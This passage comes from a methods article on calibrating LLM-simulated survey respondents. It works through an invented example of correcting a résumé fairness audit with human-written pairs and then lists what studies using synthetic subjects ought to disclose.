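**Calibrated personas.** Personas can match a population even when no individual records are available. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) draws them from a group's published demographic distribution. Chapala and colleagues used this approach. For GPT-4.1-mini, the full profiles cut the distance between the synthetic and human distributions from 0.265 to 0.090, on a scale from 0 to 1. About half of that improvement depended on ideology and party. The lean towards acceptable answers remained, even though the personas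 had the right share of each age, race and party.

### Applying the correction to an audit

The same approach could correct a fairness audit, but existing tests cover only surveys, experiments and text labelling.

An auditor would start with a large set of matched pairs that a model wrote, then choose some other base profiles at random. For these, both the model and human writers would produce a pair from the same brief, without the writers seeing the model's text. The evaluator would score everything. In this invented example, a negative gap means that women score lower:

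| Pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 2,000 pairs written by the model | −2.0 points |
| Model-written pairs for 200 other profiles | −1.9 points |
| Human-written pairs for the same 200 profiles | −0.4 points |

Replacing the model's text with human text shifts the gap by 1.5 points, from −2.0 to −0.5. If the shift typically varies by 6 points from one profile to another, its margin of error is about ±0.8. If the gaps between model-written versions vary by 5 points, the margin for the corrected gap is about ±0.9. The original gap looked conclusive because its margin was only ±0.2. But most of that gap came from the generated text, and the remaining 0.5 points are within the margin of error, so the corrected gap could be zero.

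As in a survey, the best weight would usually be below 1, and the human-written pairs alone might be nearly as precise as the combined estimate. The shift would still be useful as an estimate of how much bias the generator added. It applies only to one combination of generator and evaluator, since another evaluator may react differently to the same wording. But to test another evaluator, the auditor would only have to rescore the existing human-written pairs.

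How auditors collect the human-written pairs also determines what the corrected audit measures. People asked to write a résumé "for a woman" may add their own stereotypes. If they write without knowing the applicant's sex and software adds the name afterwards, the gap reflects the evaluator's response to the name. If men and women submit their own résumés, the gap also includes real differences between their careers.

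### What to disclose

A researcher who can try many models and prompts can keep going until the synthetic answers look right, a danger named in the title of *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*. Registering the predictions in advance prevents this. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used the 2025 round of a Baltimore survey to build 1,271 simulated respondents, then generated predictions for the next round before the researchers or the model had access to any of its answers. That round eventually had 1,161 human respondents. The registered comparisons covered the average answer, the spread of answers and the differences between demographic groups, so the researchers could not later report only the measure that looked best.

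A report on any study with synthetic subjects should disclose:

- which profiles, answers or conversations are synthetic, with a label wherever they appear, as Chapala and colleagues recommend;
- the exact version of every model, the dates of use, the full prompts and the settings;
- where the personas came from, and which combinations of attributes the researchers compared with real data;
- how many models, prompts and settings they tried, and how they chose the final ones;
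- how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, and whether their answers influenced the prompt or the training;
- the human-only estimate beside the corrected one, with both margins of error, the weight on the model and the correlation;
- the same figures for each group, including the number of real people behind them;
- how many refusals, unreadable answers, faulty pairs and broken roles occurred in each group, and what the researchers did with them;
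- for an audit, what else differed between the two versions of each profile, and the results for placebo pairs and planted disparities.
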